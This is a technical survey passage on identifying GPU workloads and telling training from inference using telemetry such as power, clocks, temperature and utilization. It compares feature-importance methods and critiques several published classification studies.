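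*Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, 2025) describes language model training on servers with AMD MI300X GPUs, where the hotter GPUs ran more slowly and held back the cooler ones. A cool GPU's pauses may therefore come from a hotter GPU in the same job rather than from the design of the training program.

Much of the information in the SM clock is also in the power readings. Aaryan and Zhou measured 0.99 bits of mutual information between the two, about as much information as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 with clock readings alone and 0.73 with temperature readings alone, though both sets included the CPU's. SuperCloud's architecture challenge has no comparable result because its data contain no clock readings.

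### Fixed clocks and power caps

Operators can lock the SM clock to keep it from varying, as Wassermann and colleagues did at 1,980 MHz with a single nvidia-smi command. This can make power easier to interpret, because power then depends more directly on how much of the chip a job keeps active. The GPU may still slow down, however, when it reaches a power or temperature limit.

Under a lower power cap, more jobs reach the limit, so the clock varies more. Differences between chips may also grow. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the cap on twelve V100s from 300 W to 150 W, the spread in running time for the same program rose from 9% to 18%.

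An operator who logs clock speeds should also record the power cap, any fixed clock setting, and the reason NVML reports for each slowdown. Otherwise, a policy change that lowers every clock in the data center could look like a change in customers' workloads.

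## Testing signals alone and removing them one at a time

GPU monitoring signals overlap heavily. Temperature follows power, the SM clock drops when power reaches its limit, and Cankur and colleagues found that GPU utilization rose and fell with both power and temperature across jobs on Perlmutter. An operator who trains an accurate classifier on all of these signals still doesn't know which ones made it accurate. There are several ways to find out, and their results can differ widely because each measures something different.

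### Ways to measure a contribution

A *single-signal test* trains a classifier on only one signal. Its score is what an operator could expect from logging only that signal. A *removal test* trains one classifier on all the signals and another on all but one, then compares their scores. The difference is what an operator who logs all the signals would lose by dropping that one. Both tests need a new classifier each time, because a classifier trained with a signal hasn't learned to identify jobs without it.

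The results of both tests depend on how good the classifier is. *Mutual information* avoids this by measuring what a perfect classifier could learn from a signal. If Y is the kind of job and X is the signal, then

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the kind of job before seeing the signal, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Two equally common kinds of job start with 1 bit of uncertainty, and eight start with 3 bits. I(Y;X) corresponds to the single-signal test. The removal test corresponds to the conditional form:

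I(Y;Xi | all other signals) = H(Y | all other signals) − H(Y | all signals)

This is how much signal i reduces the uncertainty that remains once the other signals are known. It is very hard to estimate. If an operator sorts each of seven signals into ten levels, there are ten million possible combinations, and a few hundred windows will leave almost all of them empty.

*Permutation importance* takes less compute because it reuses the trained classifier. The operator shuffles one signal among the test windows, for example by giving each window the power readings of another, and measures how far accuracy falls. The operator must shuffle all the features derived from that signal together. Shuffling creates some windows that could never occur, such as 700 W on a GPU with nothing running, and the classifier's mistakes on those are a poor guide to its behavior on real jobs.

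A random forest computes *tree-based importance* as it trains. Each split in a tree should leave the windows on either side less mixed. One measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group of 50 training and 50 inference windows has an impurity of 0.5. If a split on mean power sends 45 training and 5 inference windows one way and the rest the other way, both sides have an impurity of 0.18, and the reduction of 0.32 counts toward the importance of mean power. Tang and colleagues used this kind of importance to rank features on SuperCloud. Because it is computed from the training data, a feature that only helps the forest memorize individual jobs, such as an exact memory level, can rank as high as one that works on new jobs.

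*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the classifier's score above chance. The method adds the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each signal raises the score when it joins. With only two signals, A and B, this comes to

share of A = ½ × [score(A) − chance] + ½ × [score(A and B) − score(B)]

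which is halfway between what A achieves alone and what its removal costs. Shapley values always add up to the full score above chance, whereas the results of single-signal and removal tests generally don't. The drawback is the number of classifiers to train, since seven signals have 128 possible subsets. The common software version, SHAP, avoids this by dividing up a trained model's predictions instead of its accuracy.

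Gebreyesus, Dalton and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Data Center Optimizations*, compared SHAP with tree-based and permutation rankings on readings from an Italian computing cluster. They retrained their models on the top ten features from each ranking, and the SHAP features gave lower errors. But the models predicted the data center's energy demand and air temperature, so this is only weak evidence that SHAP would be best for identifying jobs.

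| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Single-signal test | How well could an operator do with this signal alone? |
| Removal test | How much would an operator who has all the signals lose by dropping it? |
| I(Y;X) | How much could a perfect classifier learn from it alone? |
| I(Y;Xi \| all other signals) | How much could it add for a perfect classifier that has everything else? |
| Permutation importance | How much does this trained classifier rely on it? |
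| Tree-based importance | How much did it help to sort the training examples? |
| Shapley value | What is its share of the total score, averaged over every order of adding signals? |

### Two examples where the measures disagree

Suppose an operator wants to separate training from inference, and the two are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the first example, the operator has two signals that are copies of each other. Either one alone gives 90% accuracy, and so do both together, so removing one doesn't lower accuracy. If the operator concluded from the removal test that both signals were worthless and dropped both, accuracy would fall to 50%. Free and used memory, which are both in the data that Tang and colleagues released, are close to being such a pair.

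In the second example, each of the two signals is either high or low, and all four combinations are equally common. A job is training if exactly one signal is high and inference otherwise. Half the jobs with a high first signal are training, as are half the jobs with a low one, so the first signal is useless alone. The same is true of the second signal, but the two together identify every job.

| For either signal | Two copies | Useful only together |
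|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of both together | 90% | 100% |
| Loss when removed | 0 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value | 20 points | 25 points |
| I(Y;X) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| I(Y;X \| the other signal) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

(The 0.53 bits assumes a signal with two levels that is wrong equally often in both directions.)

The permutation importance of the two copies depends on how the classifier uses them. If it uses only one, shuffling that one lowers the score by 40 points and shuffling the other has no effect. A forest that relied on both equally would lose about 20 points when either was shuffled. In the second example, tree-based importance is assigned entirely to whichever signal the tree uses second, because the first split leaves both sides as mixed as before.

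Real signals rarely cancel out so exactly, but partial cancellation is common. For example, an operator needs both memory utilization and GPU utilization to estimate whether a job is memory-bound.

A signal's rank therefore depends on the task and on which other signals are available. Power could be the most valuable signal for an operator who logs nothing else, but add almost nothing for one who already logs clocks, temperature and utilization.

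### Eight workloads on one workstation

Aaryan and Zhou tested signals alone and removed them one at a time in an experiment published in October 2026 in their survey of thermal attacks on autonomous vehicles. They wanted to know whether a program without administrator rights could identify what else was running on the same computer.

The computer had an Intel Xeon CPU and an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Four of the eight workloads were image classifiers running on the GPU: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. The other four ran on the CPU: an idle baseline, matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and a hashing program. Aaryan and Zhou recorded each workload 12 times in each of two sessions, for a total of 192 windows. Each window lasted 25 seconds, with ten readings a second.

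They logged three GPU signals (power, temperature and SM clock) and four CPU signals (two temperatures, the average clock speed, and how much clock speed varied between cores). For each of the seven signals, they computed the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and slope, and gave these 35 features to a random forest.

| Signals available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.958 |
| All except GPU power | 0.842 |
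| Frequency only | 0.787 |
| CPU signals only | 0.762 |
| Temperature only | 0.726 |
| GPU power only | 0.709 |
| Timing only | 0.297 |
| All seven, labels shuffled | about 0.13 |

Guessing would score 0.125. The timing group isn't one of the seven listed signals, and the paper doesn't define it.

GPU power has the lowest score of the four main groups when used alone, but without it the forest labeled only 162 of the 192 windows correctly, compared with 184 using all seven signals. The 95% interval for the full set is 0.92 to 0.98. The interval without GPU power excludes the full set's score, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

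GPU power alone scores 0.584 above guessing, while removing it from the full set of signals lowers the score by 0.116. If the other six signals are treated as a single block, GPU power has a Shapley value of 0.35 and the block has 0.48. Splitting the block into separate signals could change GPU power's value, so even this measure, which seems the fairest, depends on how the experimenter groups the signals.

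Aaryan and Zhou also reported mutual information between pairs of signals, but not between a signal and the workload. The two CPU temperatures shared 1.29 bits, more than the 0.99 bits shared by GPU power and the SM clock. For comparison, identifying one of eight equally common workloads takes 3 bits. The signals therefore overlap, but the information they share may not be what identifies the workload. When they removed GPU power, the SM clock was still available but evidently couldn't make up for the loss.

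They published no removal test for temperature, but they did add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 °C to the temperature data, and macro-F1 was still 0.953. Temperature alone scored 0.726, so it seems to be useful alone but nearly redundant beside frequency and power, much like one of the two copies in the first example. Adding noise is a weaker test than removing the signal, however, because a 20 °C difference between two workloads would still be mostly detectable.

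Another variant removed GPU power, rounded temperatures to the nearest 2 °C and cut the readings to one per second. It scored 0.822, which is 0.02 lower than the variant that only removed GPU power. This small drop is mildly encouraging for operators who log once a second, at least when the features are simple averages and ranges.

### Why this isn't a ranking of GPU counters

Four of the eight workloads ran on the CPU, and more than half the signals were CPU sensors. The frequency and temperature groups include readings from both processors, so they can respond to all eight workloads. GPU power is a single reading from a processor that the four CPU workloads barely used, so it could rank low just because a GPU sensor is bad at identifying CPU jobs.

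Suppose GPU power identified all four GPU jobs perfectly but contained no information about which CPU job was running. The classifier would recognize that the GPU was idle and then have to guess among four, so its expected score would be

(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.625

The actual score was 0.709, higher than this supposed maximum. Even if the GPU jobs were all classified correctly, the average F1 on the CPU jobs must have been at least 0.42.

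Sampling error probably doesn't explain all of the excess over chance. Random guessing would classify about 24 of the 96 CPU windows correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4. An F1 of 0.42 corresponds to roughly 40 correct, nearly four standard deviations higher. This calculation is approximate because the windows may not be fully independent.

GPU power may really have responded to the CPU jobs, because a busy CPU warms the air inside the case and a warmer GPU draws more power. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a study of identifying models from power and temperature, found this effect large enough to distort its recordings. If the same effect occurred here, GPU power does carry information about the CPU jobs, but that information would probably disappear in a server with different airflow.

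Drift is at least as plausible. Aaryan and Zhou interleaved the workloads but don't say whether they randomized the order. If the workloads always ran in the same sequence, the first CPU job would always follow a GPU job and start with a warm GPU. The GPU's falling power would then identify that job by its place in the sequence. Recognizing one of the four CPU jobs this way would be enough, because it would raise the expected maximum from 0.625 to 0.75.

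Neither of their controls would have detected this. A classifier trained on one session and tested on the other scored 0.941 on average, but a fixed sequence would be the same in both sessions. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between windows and workloads whatever caused it, so the score would fall to chance with or without drift. The shuffled result does make it unlikely that a mistake in the evaluation had revealed the correct labels to the classifier.

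Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU return to 28 °C before every recording to remove leftover heat. Gargiulo and Kulp reloaded the model for each run so that earlier activity wouldn't affect the measurement, although reloading doesn't necessarily cool the GPU. The simplest check would be to randomize the order of the jobs and test whether GPU power can identify the *previous* job. If it can, some of its apparent value in identifying the current job comes from the effects of earlier jobs.

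In a smaller test by Aaryan and Zhou, which included only GPU jobs, a classifier given only GPU telemetry distinguished four small networks with a macro-F1 of 0.908. That score comes from just 32 windows, and its interval runs from 0.78 to 1.0. The result supports the idea that GPU counters are enough to tell networks apart on a quiet machine, but Aaryan and Zhou didn't break the score down by signal.

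All four GPU workloads were image classifiers, so nothing in the experiment tests whether any of these signals separates training from inference.

### When another job shares the GPU

Aaryan and Zhou also tested the four GPU workloads while something else was running:

| Condition | Macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload alone | 0.958 | 0.85 to 1.0 |
| Another job on the CPU | 0.829 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
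| Another job on the GPU | 0.582 | 0.34 to 0.76 |

Random guessing among four classes would score 0.25. The fall to 0.582 is well outside the first interval. The fall to 0.829 is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it would make sense if the classifier had been relying partly on CPU sensors to identify GPU jobs. For example, a network that needs more data preparation keeps the CPU busier, and a second CPU job would hide that difference.

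The paper doesn't report whether the classifier's training data included recordings from shared GPUs. If it didn't, some of the loss may come from unfamiliar conditions, and an operator could recover that part by training on such recordings. If the training data did include them, the loss came from the second job obscuring the information.

Chaudhuri and colleagues found that running a second job reduced accuracy much less. Their classifier identified families of language models from two-minute recordings of power and temperature with an average accuracy of 89%, which stayed at 89% when a matrix multiplication ran alongside. They describe a GPU partitioned between the jobs, which might have kept the jobs from slowing each other down, and their recordings were almost five times as long. They gave the classifier both signals together and report no separate scores, so their study doesn't help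 to rank power against temperature.

### A removal test that cost nothing

In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) did another test of this kind, with far more networks and much more detailed data. They ran 60 pretrained networks on a Tesla T4 and summarized each run of ten inferences with NVIDIA's profiler nvprof. They collected 20 of these profiles per network, trained on three-quarters of them and tested on the rest.

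Each profile lists the kernels that ran, how long they took, and the program's calls to the GPU software. It also contains the average, minimum and maximum of a few system signals, including the SM and memory clocks, temperature and power. NVML provides similar system signals, but nothing as detailed as kernel names.

| Features available | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 99.1% |
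| System signals only | 61.3% | 31.5% |
| Everything except system signals | 100% | 99.2% |
| Kernels only | 100% | 99.4% |
| Software calls only | 100% | 83.4% |

Clocks, temperature and power alone identify the network 61.3% of the time, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 networks. Removing these system signals doesn't reduce the random forest's accuracy, because kernel names are enough to identify the network. Yet the system signals get a Shapley value of about 30 points when the features are split into system signals and everything else. Removal tests are therefore better than Shapley values for deciding what to stop logging, because they show which signals an operator can drop without losing accuracy.

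Anwar and colleagues argue that the system signals reflect spurious correlations, because the forest scored 100% on its training data and only 61.3% on the test data. That gap isn't very informative, since a forest of deep trees will fit almost any training set perfectly. Their sample profiles support the claim better. The temperature was 51 to 52 °C throughout a run of the image classifier GoogLeNet, and 61 to 63 °C throughout a run of the language model RoBERTa. The listed timings imply that the GPU worked for only about 0.04 seconds in the first run and 0.6 seconds in the second. That is too little work to heat a GPU by ten degrees, so the difference must have been there before the runs began.

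One possible explanation is that all 20 profiles of each network were recorded in a row, letting each network warm the GPU to its own typical level. A random split would then put runs from the same warm period in both the training and test sets, and temperature would identify the network through heat left by the preceding runs. Only a test that holds out whole recording sessions could show how much of the 61.3% depends on this.

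Removing features can even improve accuracy when conditions change. Anwar and colleagues trained on networks with 1,000 output categories and tested on versions with ten. Logistic regression scored 58.7% with all 450 kernel features in this test and 100% with the best 25. The extra features had apparently made the classifier rely on details of the original versions. A removal test on familiar jobs could therefore make a signal look useful when it reduces accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so the operator should run the test with the same grouped split they would use to judge the classifier.

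### The ranking can change with the hardware

The most informative signals can differ between cards. *Hot Pixels* (2023) describes tests that ran different arithmetic instructions on two graphics cards. NVIDIA's RTX 3060 reached its maximum clock of 1.905 GHz, so the instructions differed in power and temperature. Both signals grouped the instructions identically, so they were nearly redundant on that card. AMD's RX 6600 reached its 100 W power limit instead, so the instructions would have to differ more in clock speed. A removal test might find power dispensable on both cards, on the RTX 3060 because temperature provides the same grouping and on the RX 6600 because power is held at its limit.

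A removal test on data-center GPUs would need to include both jobs that reach the power limit and jobs that don't, because the SM clock will look useless if no job reaches the limit.

### What a test of the usual counters would involve

Rahman and Tajdari have the most relevant data, with nine counters and a large set of training and inference runs, but they report no tests of single signals or of removing signals. They take the eight-point gap between logistic regression and their random forest as confirmation that the forest uses interactions between features. A support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, scored 96.2%, closing most of the gap.

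The gap shows that straight-line boundaries aren't enough, but a classifier can need curved boundaries even when signals don't interact. For example, if inference jobs had either very low or very high variation in power and training jobs were in between, logistic regression couldn't separate them with a single weight on power variation, but a tree could with two thresholds. Removing signals in pairs would give more direct evidence of interactions. If removing either of two signals lowers performance only a little but removing both lowers it a lot, each can stand in for the other. If removing either one lowers performance nearly as much as removing both, the classifier needs them together.

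Testing nine counters takes nine classifiers for the single-signal tests, nine for the removal tests and 36 for the pairs. Training a classifier on each of the 511 non-empty subsets would also give exact Shapley values, and would take a modest amount of computing with a random forest. An operator should repeat the tests for each question about a job.

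## Which signals tell network architectures apart on the MIT SuperCloud

Public work on which of the usual counters identify a neural network on data-center GPUs starts with the 2022 challenge by Tang and colleagues. Researchers had classified cluster jobs from monitoring data before, but not all of that data was public. Tang and colleagues released theirs with a list of open problems, including whether some features could be left out without reducing accuracy, which a removal test can check.

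The labelled data come from 3,430 training jobs on SuperCloud's V100 GPUs. The jobs trained 26 networks, many of them closely related. Nine are versions of U-Net, which divides an image into regions; these account for 1,431 of the jobs. Eleven are image classifiers from the VGG, Inception and ResNet families, two are language models, and four are graph networks, which work on structures such as molecules. The challenge provides seven signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw.

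The data include no inference jobs and no clock speeds. The lack of clock speeds may not matter much, since both training programs that Sinha and colleagues tested usually ran V100s at their maximum clock speed.

### Twenty-eight numbers for a minute of readings

Each window has 540 readings of every signal over about a minute, or 3,780 numbers in all. Tang and colleagues tried two ways of condensing them. One was *principal component analysis* (PCA), which replaces the numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums, chosen because they vary most between windows.

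The other was to multiply the signals together. They first standardized the data, which means subtracting the average over the whole collection of jobs and dividing by the standard deviation. For each pair of signals j and k, they then multiplied the two standardized readings at every moment and added up the products:

entry(j, k) = xj(1) × xk(1) + xj(2) × xk(2) + … + xj(540) × xk(540)

Seven signals make 21 pairs, and each signal's product with itself adds 7 more numbers, for a total of 28. These are the distinct entries of MᵀM, where M is the table of standardized readings.

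Tang and colleagues gave both kinds of summary to a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM). They also trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series in order, on the uncondensed readings. The table gives their accuracy on the first minute of each job, the middle minute and minutes chosen at random:

| Classifier and input | First | Middle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 products | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
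| Random forest, PCA | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| SVM, 28 products | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| SVM, PCA | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| LSTM, all readings | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the 540 moments of a window would not change the 28 products, as long as the seven readings from each moment stayed together. The forest therefore reached 93.0% without any information about the order of the readings. The LSTM received the readings in order and did no better on the middle minute, even though Tang and colleagues reported its score from its best round of training, which slightly inflates it. The levels of the signals and the way they vary together seem to be enough to tell these networks apart.

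Logging less often, at sixty readings a minute, would make the averages of these products noisier but wouldn't change what the products measure. Power on newer GPUs is the exception, because NVML's default reading there is a one-second average that smooths out much of the variation a V100 would report.

The forest did 3 to 4.5 points better with the products than with PCA on the middle and random windows. This may be because relations between signals help to identify a network. Two networks with the same average power and memory utilization could still have different products if power peaks when memory utilization is high in one and when it is low in the other.

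The gain could also come simply from discarding timing. PCA features depend on when each dip occurs, so two windows from the same job can look different just because one starts half a training step later. Adding up products over the window removes that difference, whether or not the relations between signals matter. Comparing a forest trained on only the seven squares with one trained on all 28 numbers would help separate the two explanations, but Tang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

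The products made the SVM 4 to 15 points worse, possibly because of scaling. Tang and colleagues standardized the signals before multiplying them and don't mention rescaling the products. A flat signal 3 units from average gives an entry of 4,860, while one 0.1 units away gives 5.4. An SVM is sensitive to such differences in size, whereas a tree only compares values with a threshold.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on the rare networks. The four graph networks make up about 4% of the jobs. If each job counted equally, a classifier could get every graph-network job wrong and still reach about 96% accuracy, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.85.

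### How much the first minute contains

With the 28 products, the forest's error rate was 7.0% on the middle minute and 18.2% on the first. This fits well with Tang and colleagues' explanation that jobs start by loading and preparing data in much the same way. The two sets don't include exactly the same jobs, but that difference is too small to account for the gap. The first-minute set has roughly 500 more GPU series than any of the others, which is less than 3% of its 18,238 series. Even if the classifier got all the extra series wrong, they would account for under 3 of the 11 points.

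The first minute of readings still contains a lot of information, enough for 81.8% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing. Some jobs probably finish loading within a few seconds and spend most of the minute training.

Timing also seems to help only at the start of a job. On the first minute, the forest did slightly better with PCA than with the products, and the SVM with PCA had its best score. Every first-minute window begins at the same stage of a job, so the time at which memory fills or power rises is comparable across windows. PCA features can capture this timing, which the products discard. This explanation is tentative because the forest's difference is only 1.4 points.

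### What the XGBoost ranking measures

Tang and colleagues ranked the 28 numbers using XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost reached 88.5% on one of the random-minute sets, slightly below the forest's 90.0% on the same windows. The three most important features were:

1. the covariance between "GPU % Utilization" and "CPU % Utilization"
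2. the variance of GPU utilization
3. the variance of power draw

The first entry is puzzling because the challenge data contain no CPU signals. The intended signal may be memory utilization, since it is the only other one measured as a percentage. If so, the product would combine the two counters needed to estimate whether a job is memory-bound.

The words "variance" and "covariance" are a bigger problem. A variance measures how far a signal moves around its own mean, but the formula in the paper doesn't subtract each job's mean. It subtracts the average over all jobs, so each entry mixes two things:

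entry(j, k) = 540 × (mean of j × mean of k + covariance of j and k)

The means and covariance here are those of the standardized signals within one window. For a signal multiplied by itself, the entry is 540 times the sum of its squared mean and its variance.

Suppose GPU utilization across all the jobs averages 70% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. These invented jobs would get the following entries:

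| GPU utilization during the window | Standardized readings | True variance | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | always +1 | 0 | 540 |
| 40% throughout | always −1 | 0 | 540 |
| Half the readings 100%, half 40% | +1 and −1 | 1 | 540 |
| 70% throughout | always 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flat signal one unit above the average gets an entry of 540 although its variance is zero, and a signal that swings between one unit above and one unit below the average gets the same entry. The ranking therefore doesn't show that variation in GPU utilization or power, as opposed to their levels, identifies networks.

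The exact numbers depend on how Tang and colleagues applied the standardization. If they standardized each of the 540 moments separately, a flat signal in a first-minute window would no longer be flat afterward, because the average job gets busier during that minute. In the random windows used for the ranking, the moments are statistically similar, so standardizing them separately would make little difference.

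The top-ranked feature, a covariance, has the same problem. When a GPU stays at 100% utilization throughout a job, its standardized utilization is constant, so multiplying it by memory utilization and summing the results gives a rescaled average of memory utilization. For such jobs, the feature may just measure how much of the time memory was in use.

None of this weakens the 93.0% result, because the 28 numbers together often contain enough information to separate a signal's level from its variation. If memory used is constant and not exactly average, its entry with GPU utilization depends only on the levels of the two signals. Squaring that entry and dividing by memory's entry with itself gives 540 times the squared mean of GPU utilization. Subtracting this from GPU utilization's entry with itself leaves 540 times its variance. A forest could learn a rough version of this calculation, but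 importance scores for single entries can't show whether it did.

The ranking is also weak evidence. Tang and colleagues give the order of the top three features but no importance values, so the first could be far more important than the fourth or only slightly more. They note that the model's error on its training data was close to zero, a sign of overfitting, so some of the importance may reflect memorized jobs. Memory may also rank too low because its importance is split among duplicate features. Free memory falls by as much as used memory rises, so three of the 28 numbers are copies of the same squared value, one with its sign reversed.

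Subtracting each window's mean before multiplying would fix the main problem. The seven means could then be added as separate features, and ranking all the features by importance would show whether the forest relied on levels, variation or relations between signals.

### Means and standard deviations over whole jobs

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, came closer to separating a signal's level from its variation. They used the same labelled jobs and seven signals, but with each job's full history. They divided each signal's time series into 100 or 1,000 windows and computed either the mean or the standard deviation of each window. After condensing the results with PCA, they trained an SVM, a random forest and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a job according to the most similar examples.

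The best result always came from either the means or the standard deviations. The best models identified the type of job with at least 95% accuracy, which met the target of MIT's challenge. A third method, which described each series by its strongest frequencies, was almost as accurate.

These standard deviations measure variation around each window's own mean, so a flat signal gives zero whatever its level. They give much stronger evidence than the XGBoost ranking does that variation helps to identify networks. If means and standard deviations identify networks about equally well, each can largely replace the other. A classifier that used both would have shown how much one adds to the other, but Weiss and colleagues didn't report one.

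The means and standard deviations don't completely separate level from variation, because a list of 100 means also shows slow changes. In a one-hour job, each of the 100 windows lasts 36 seconds, so a two-minute evaluation would appear as a dip in three or four consecutive means. In a ten-hour job, each window lasts six minutes, and the same evaluation would mostly show up in the standard deviation of one window. Whether a change counts as level or variation therefore depends on how long the job ran.

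Weiss and colleagues' method improves on the best earlier result by about 2 points, since Tang and colleagues' forest had already reached 93.0% from a single minute of readings. The 5-point improvement that Weiss and colleagues describe is over classifiers that used a short stretch of raw readings, the best of which reached 90%. Their method also requires a finished job, because it divides the whole series into 100 equal parts. The one-minute method would better suit an operator who wants to know what is running now.

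The comparison classifiers used either 100 or 1,000 consecutive readings, about 10 or 100 seconds' worth. For stretches from the middle of a job, the top accuracy was 90% at both lengths, so 10 seconds seems to identify the network about as well as 100. At the start of a job, accuracy depended heavily on the length of the stretch, presumably because 10 seconds often covers only loading.

These experiments give some evidence about which features of the signals matter. They all used the seven signals together, so they don't show whether power, memory or temperature contributes most.

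### Several GPUs from the same job

Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 GPU series from 3,430 jobs, because many jobs ran on several GPUs and each GPU was recorded separately. They split the series into training and test sets with StratifiedShuffleSplit, a standard tool that keeps the proportions of the 26 networks the same in both sets. The tool doesn't keep series from the same job together, so one GPU's series can be in the training set while series from the job's other GPUs are in the test set.

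GPUs working on the same job can produce nearly identical signals. When a training job gives every GPU a full copy of the network and an equal share of the batch, the GPUs use about the same amount of memory and run their computations in step. Their temperatures and power differ somewhat, but a classifier trained on one GPU's signals could recognize the others without having learned anything general about the network.

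The published counts are enough to estimate how common this must be. At most 3,429 of the 19,481 series can be the only one from their job, so at least 82% have a sibling. Weiss and colleagues put 80% of the series in the training set. If a job has k series and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is about

1 − 0.2^(k − 1)

The chance that a test series has a sibling in the training set is 80% for a job with two series and 99% for a job with four. Across all jobs, the share of test series with such a sibling is lowest, at around 82%, if 3,429 jobs have one series each and one job has all the rest. If the series were spread evenly, at five or six per job, the share would be above 99%.

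Tang and colleagues also used an 80/20 split and don't say that they grouped series by job. Their middle-minute results would be the most vulnerable to leakage between the training and test sets, because the middle windows of series from the same job cover the same minute. Random windows from the same job can cover different minutes, which might partly explain why accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower on them. But random windows also sometimes fall in the loading phase, which could explain the gap on its own.

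The classifier did much worse on the first minute than on the middle minute, and this gap is harder to attribute to windows from the same job. First-minute windows from one job also cover the same minute, so the classifier had a similar advantage there.

How much the split inflates the 93% and 95% is unknown. Anyone with the full dataset could easily measure this, because Samsi and colleagues record an anonymized job number for every GPU series. Tang and colleagues describe the smaller challenge files as containing only the windows and their labels, which aren't enough to rebuild the groups.

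Grouping by job might not be strict enough either. The dataset has an average of 132 jobs per network, and some may be repeats with the same settings. A stricter test would hold out batch sizes or numbers of GPUs, so that the classifier had to recognize ResNet-50, for instance, in a configuration missing from its training data. The test couldn't hold out whole networks, as Gargiulo and Kulp did for training and inference, because the classifier can't name a network it wasn't trained on.

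### Later work on the same data

A search found no later studies that rank these signals or remove them one at a time on the SuperCloud data. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025), the organizers' review, mentions that students in short courses at MIT worked on workload classification, but it does not compare signals. *COMPASS* (2026) uses the data, about 1.3 billion samples, to test how well a performance-analysis tool scales.

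*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses the power readings to forecast the total power draw of the cluster's GPUs, excluding CPUs and cooling. In that study, jobs starting and stopping explained only 31% of the variance in the cluster's power changes between consecutive five-minute intervals, and the rest came from changes within running jobs. A job's power can evidently shift a good deal over a few minutes, so a single one-minute window used to identify it may not be typical of the job, although the labelled jobs might be steadier than the cluster as a whole.

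The missing removal test would take little compute. Free and used memory should be kept or removed together, and so should the two temperatures, which leaves five groups: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory filled, temperature and power. These have 31 non-empty combinations, and the forest for each would train on roughly 14,000 windows with at most 28 features.

Samsi and colleagues' correlations between signals suggest that removing the temperature group would probably reduce accuracy the least, since power and utilization carry much of the same information. Removing memory might well reduce accuracy the most, because memory used overlaps little with the other signals, even though neither free nor used memory appears in the XGBoost top three. Those correlations come from users' jobs of every kind, many of them idle for long stretches, so they could be weaker among 26 networks that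 are all training.

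## Telling training from other work with nine counters read once a second

All the labeled SuperCloud jobs were training jobs, so they can't show whether the usual counters separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in June 2026 by logging nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, the SM and memory clocks, and the data sent and received over PCIe. Their classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly as training or not training.

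### The runs behind the score

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory to a B200 with 192 GB.

| Kind of run | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, BERT, and language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training set up to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of speech and image generation |
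| Not AI | 185 | 65 scientific programs, 36 cryptocurrency miners, 36 rendering or video jobs, 34 idle GPUs, 14 others |

The runs were short, with an average of about five minutes of readings each.

Rahman and Tajdari report 98.9% recall and 97.4% precision for training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which is the share of non-training windows that the classifier labeled as training. These figures imply that about 54% of the 26,496 windows were training, and that the classifier missed roughly 160 of about 14,200 training windows and wrongly flagged about 380 of the 12,300 others. Its accuracy would then be 98.0%, slightly below the reported 98.2%, perhaps because of how they averaged over the five test portions.

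The paper doesn't break down its 3.06% false-positive rate by type of work, and the rate for inference could be higher. About a third of the non-training runs weren't AI, and some of those were idle GPUs, which should be easy to recognize. If all the false positives came from inference, and inference made up the same share of non-training windows as of non-training runs, its rate would be 4.7%.

Rahman and Tajdari present 98.2% as their result for ordinary jobs, but they computed it from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the runs were ordinary. The score must therefore include disguised training. Their other tests are easier to interpret:

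| What the classifier hadn't seen | Jobs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Ordinary and disguised | 98.2% |
| The run | Ordinary | 100% |
| The workload | Ordinary | 97.6% |
| The GPU model | Apparently ordinary | 99.8% to 100% |

A workload here is a particular program and configuration, such as fine-tuning BERT, which may have many runs. The score fell from 100% to 97.6% when the classifier had no examples of the tested workload, which suggests that some of the perfect score came from recognizing familiar programs. The 97.6% is an average over roughly 90 workloads, so it could mean that the classifier got a few windows wrong in most workloads, or that it got two workloads completely wrong and the rest right. The second case would be worse for an operator, because a customer running either of those two programs would be misclassified every time.

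Even in this test, the classifier learned from workloads closely related to the one it was tested on. The language models included several sizes of Qwen 2.5, for example, so a classifier tested on one size had probably learned from others.

Detection falls when operators deliberately disguise training, to 43% for the hardest disguise that the classifier hadn't seen before.

### Levels in the first stage, shapes in the second

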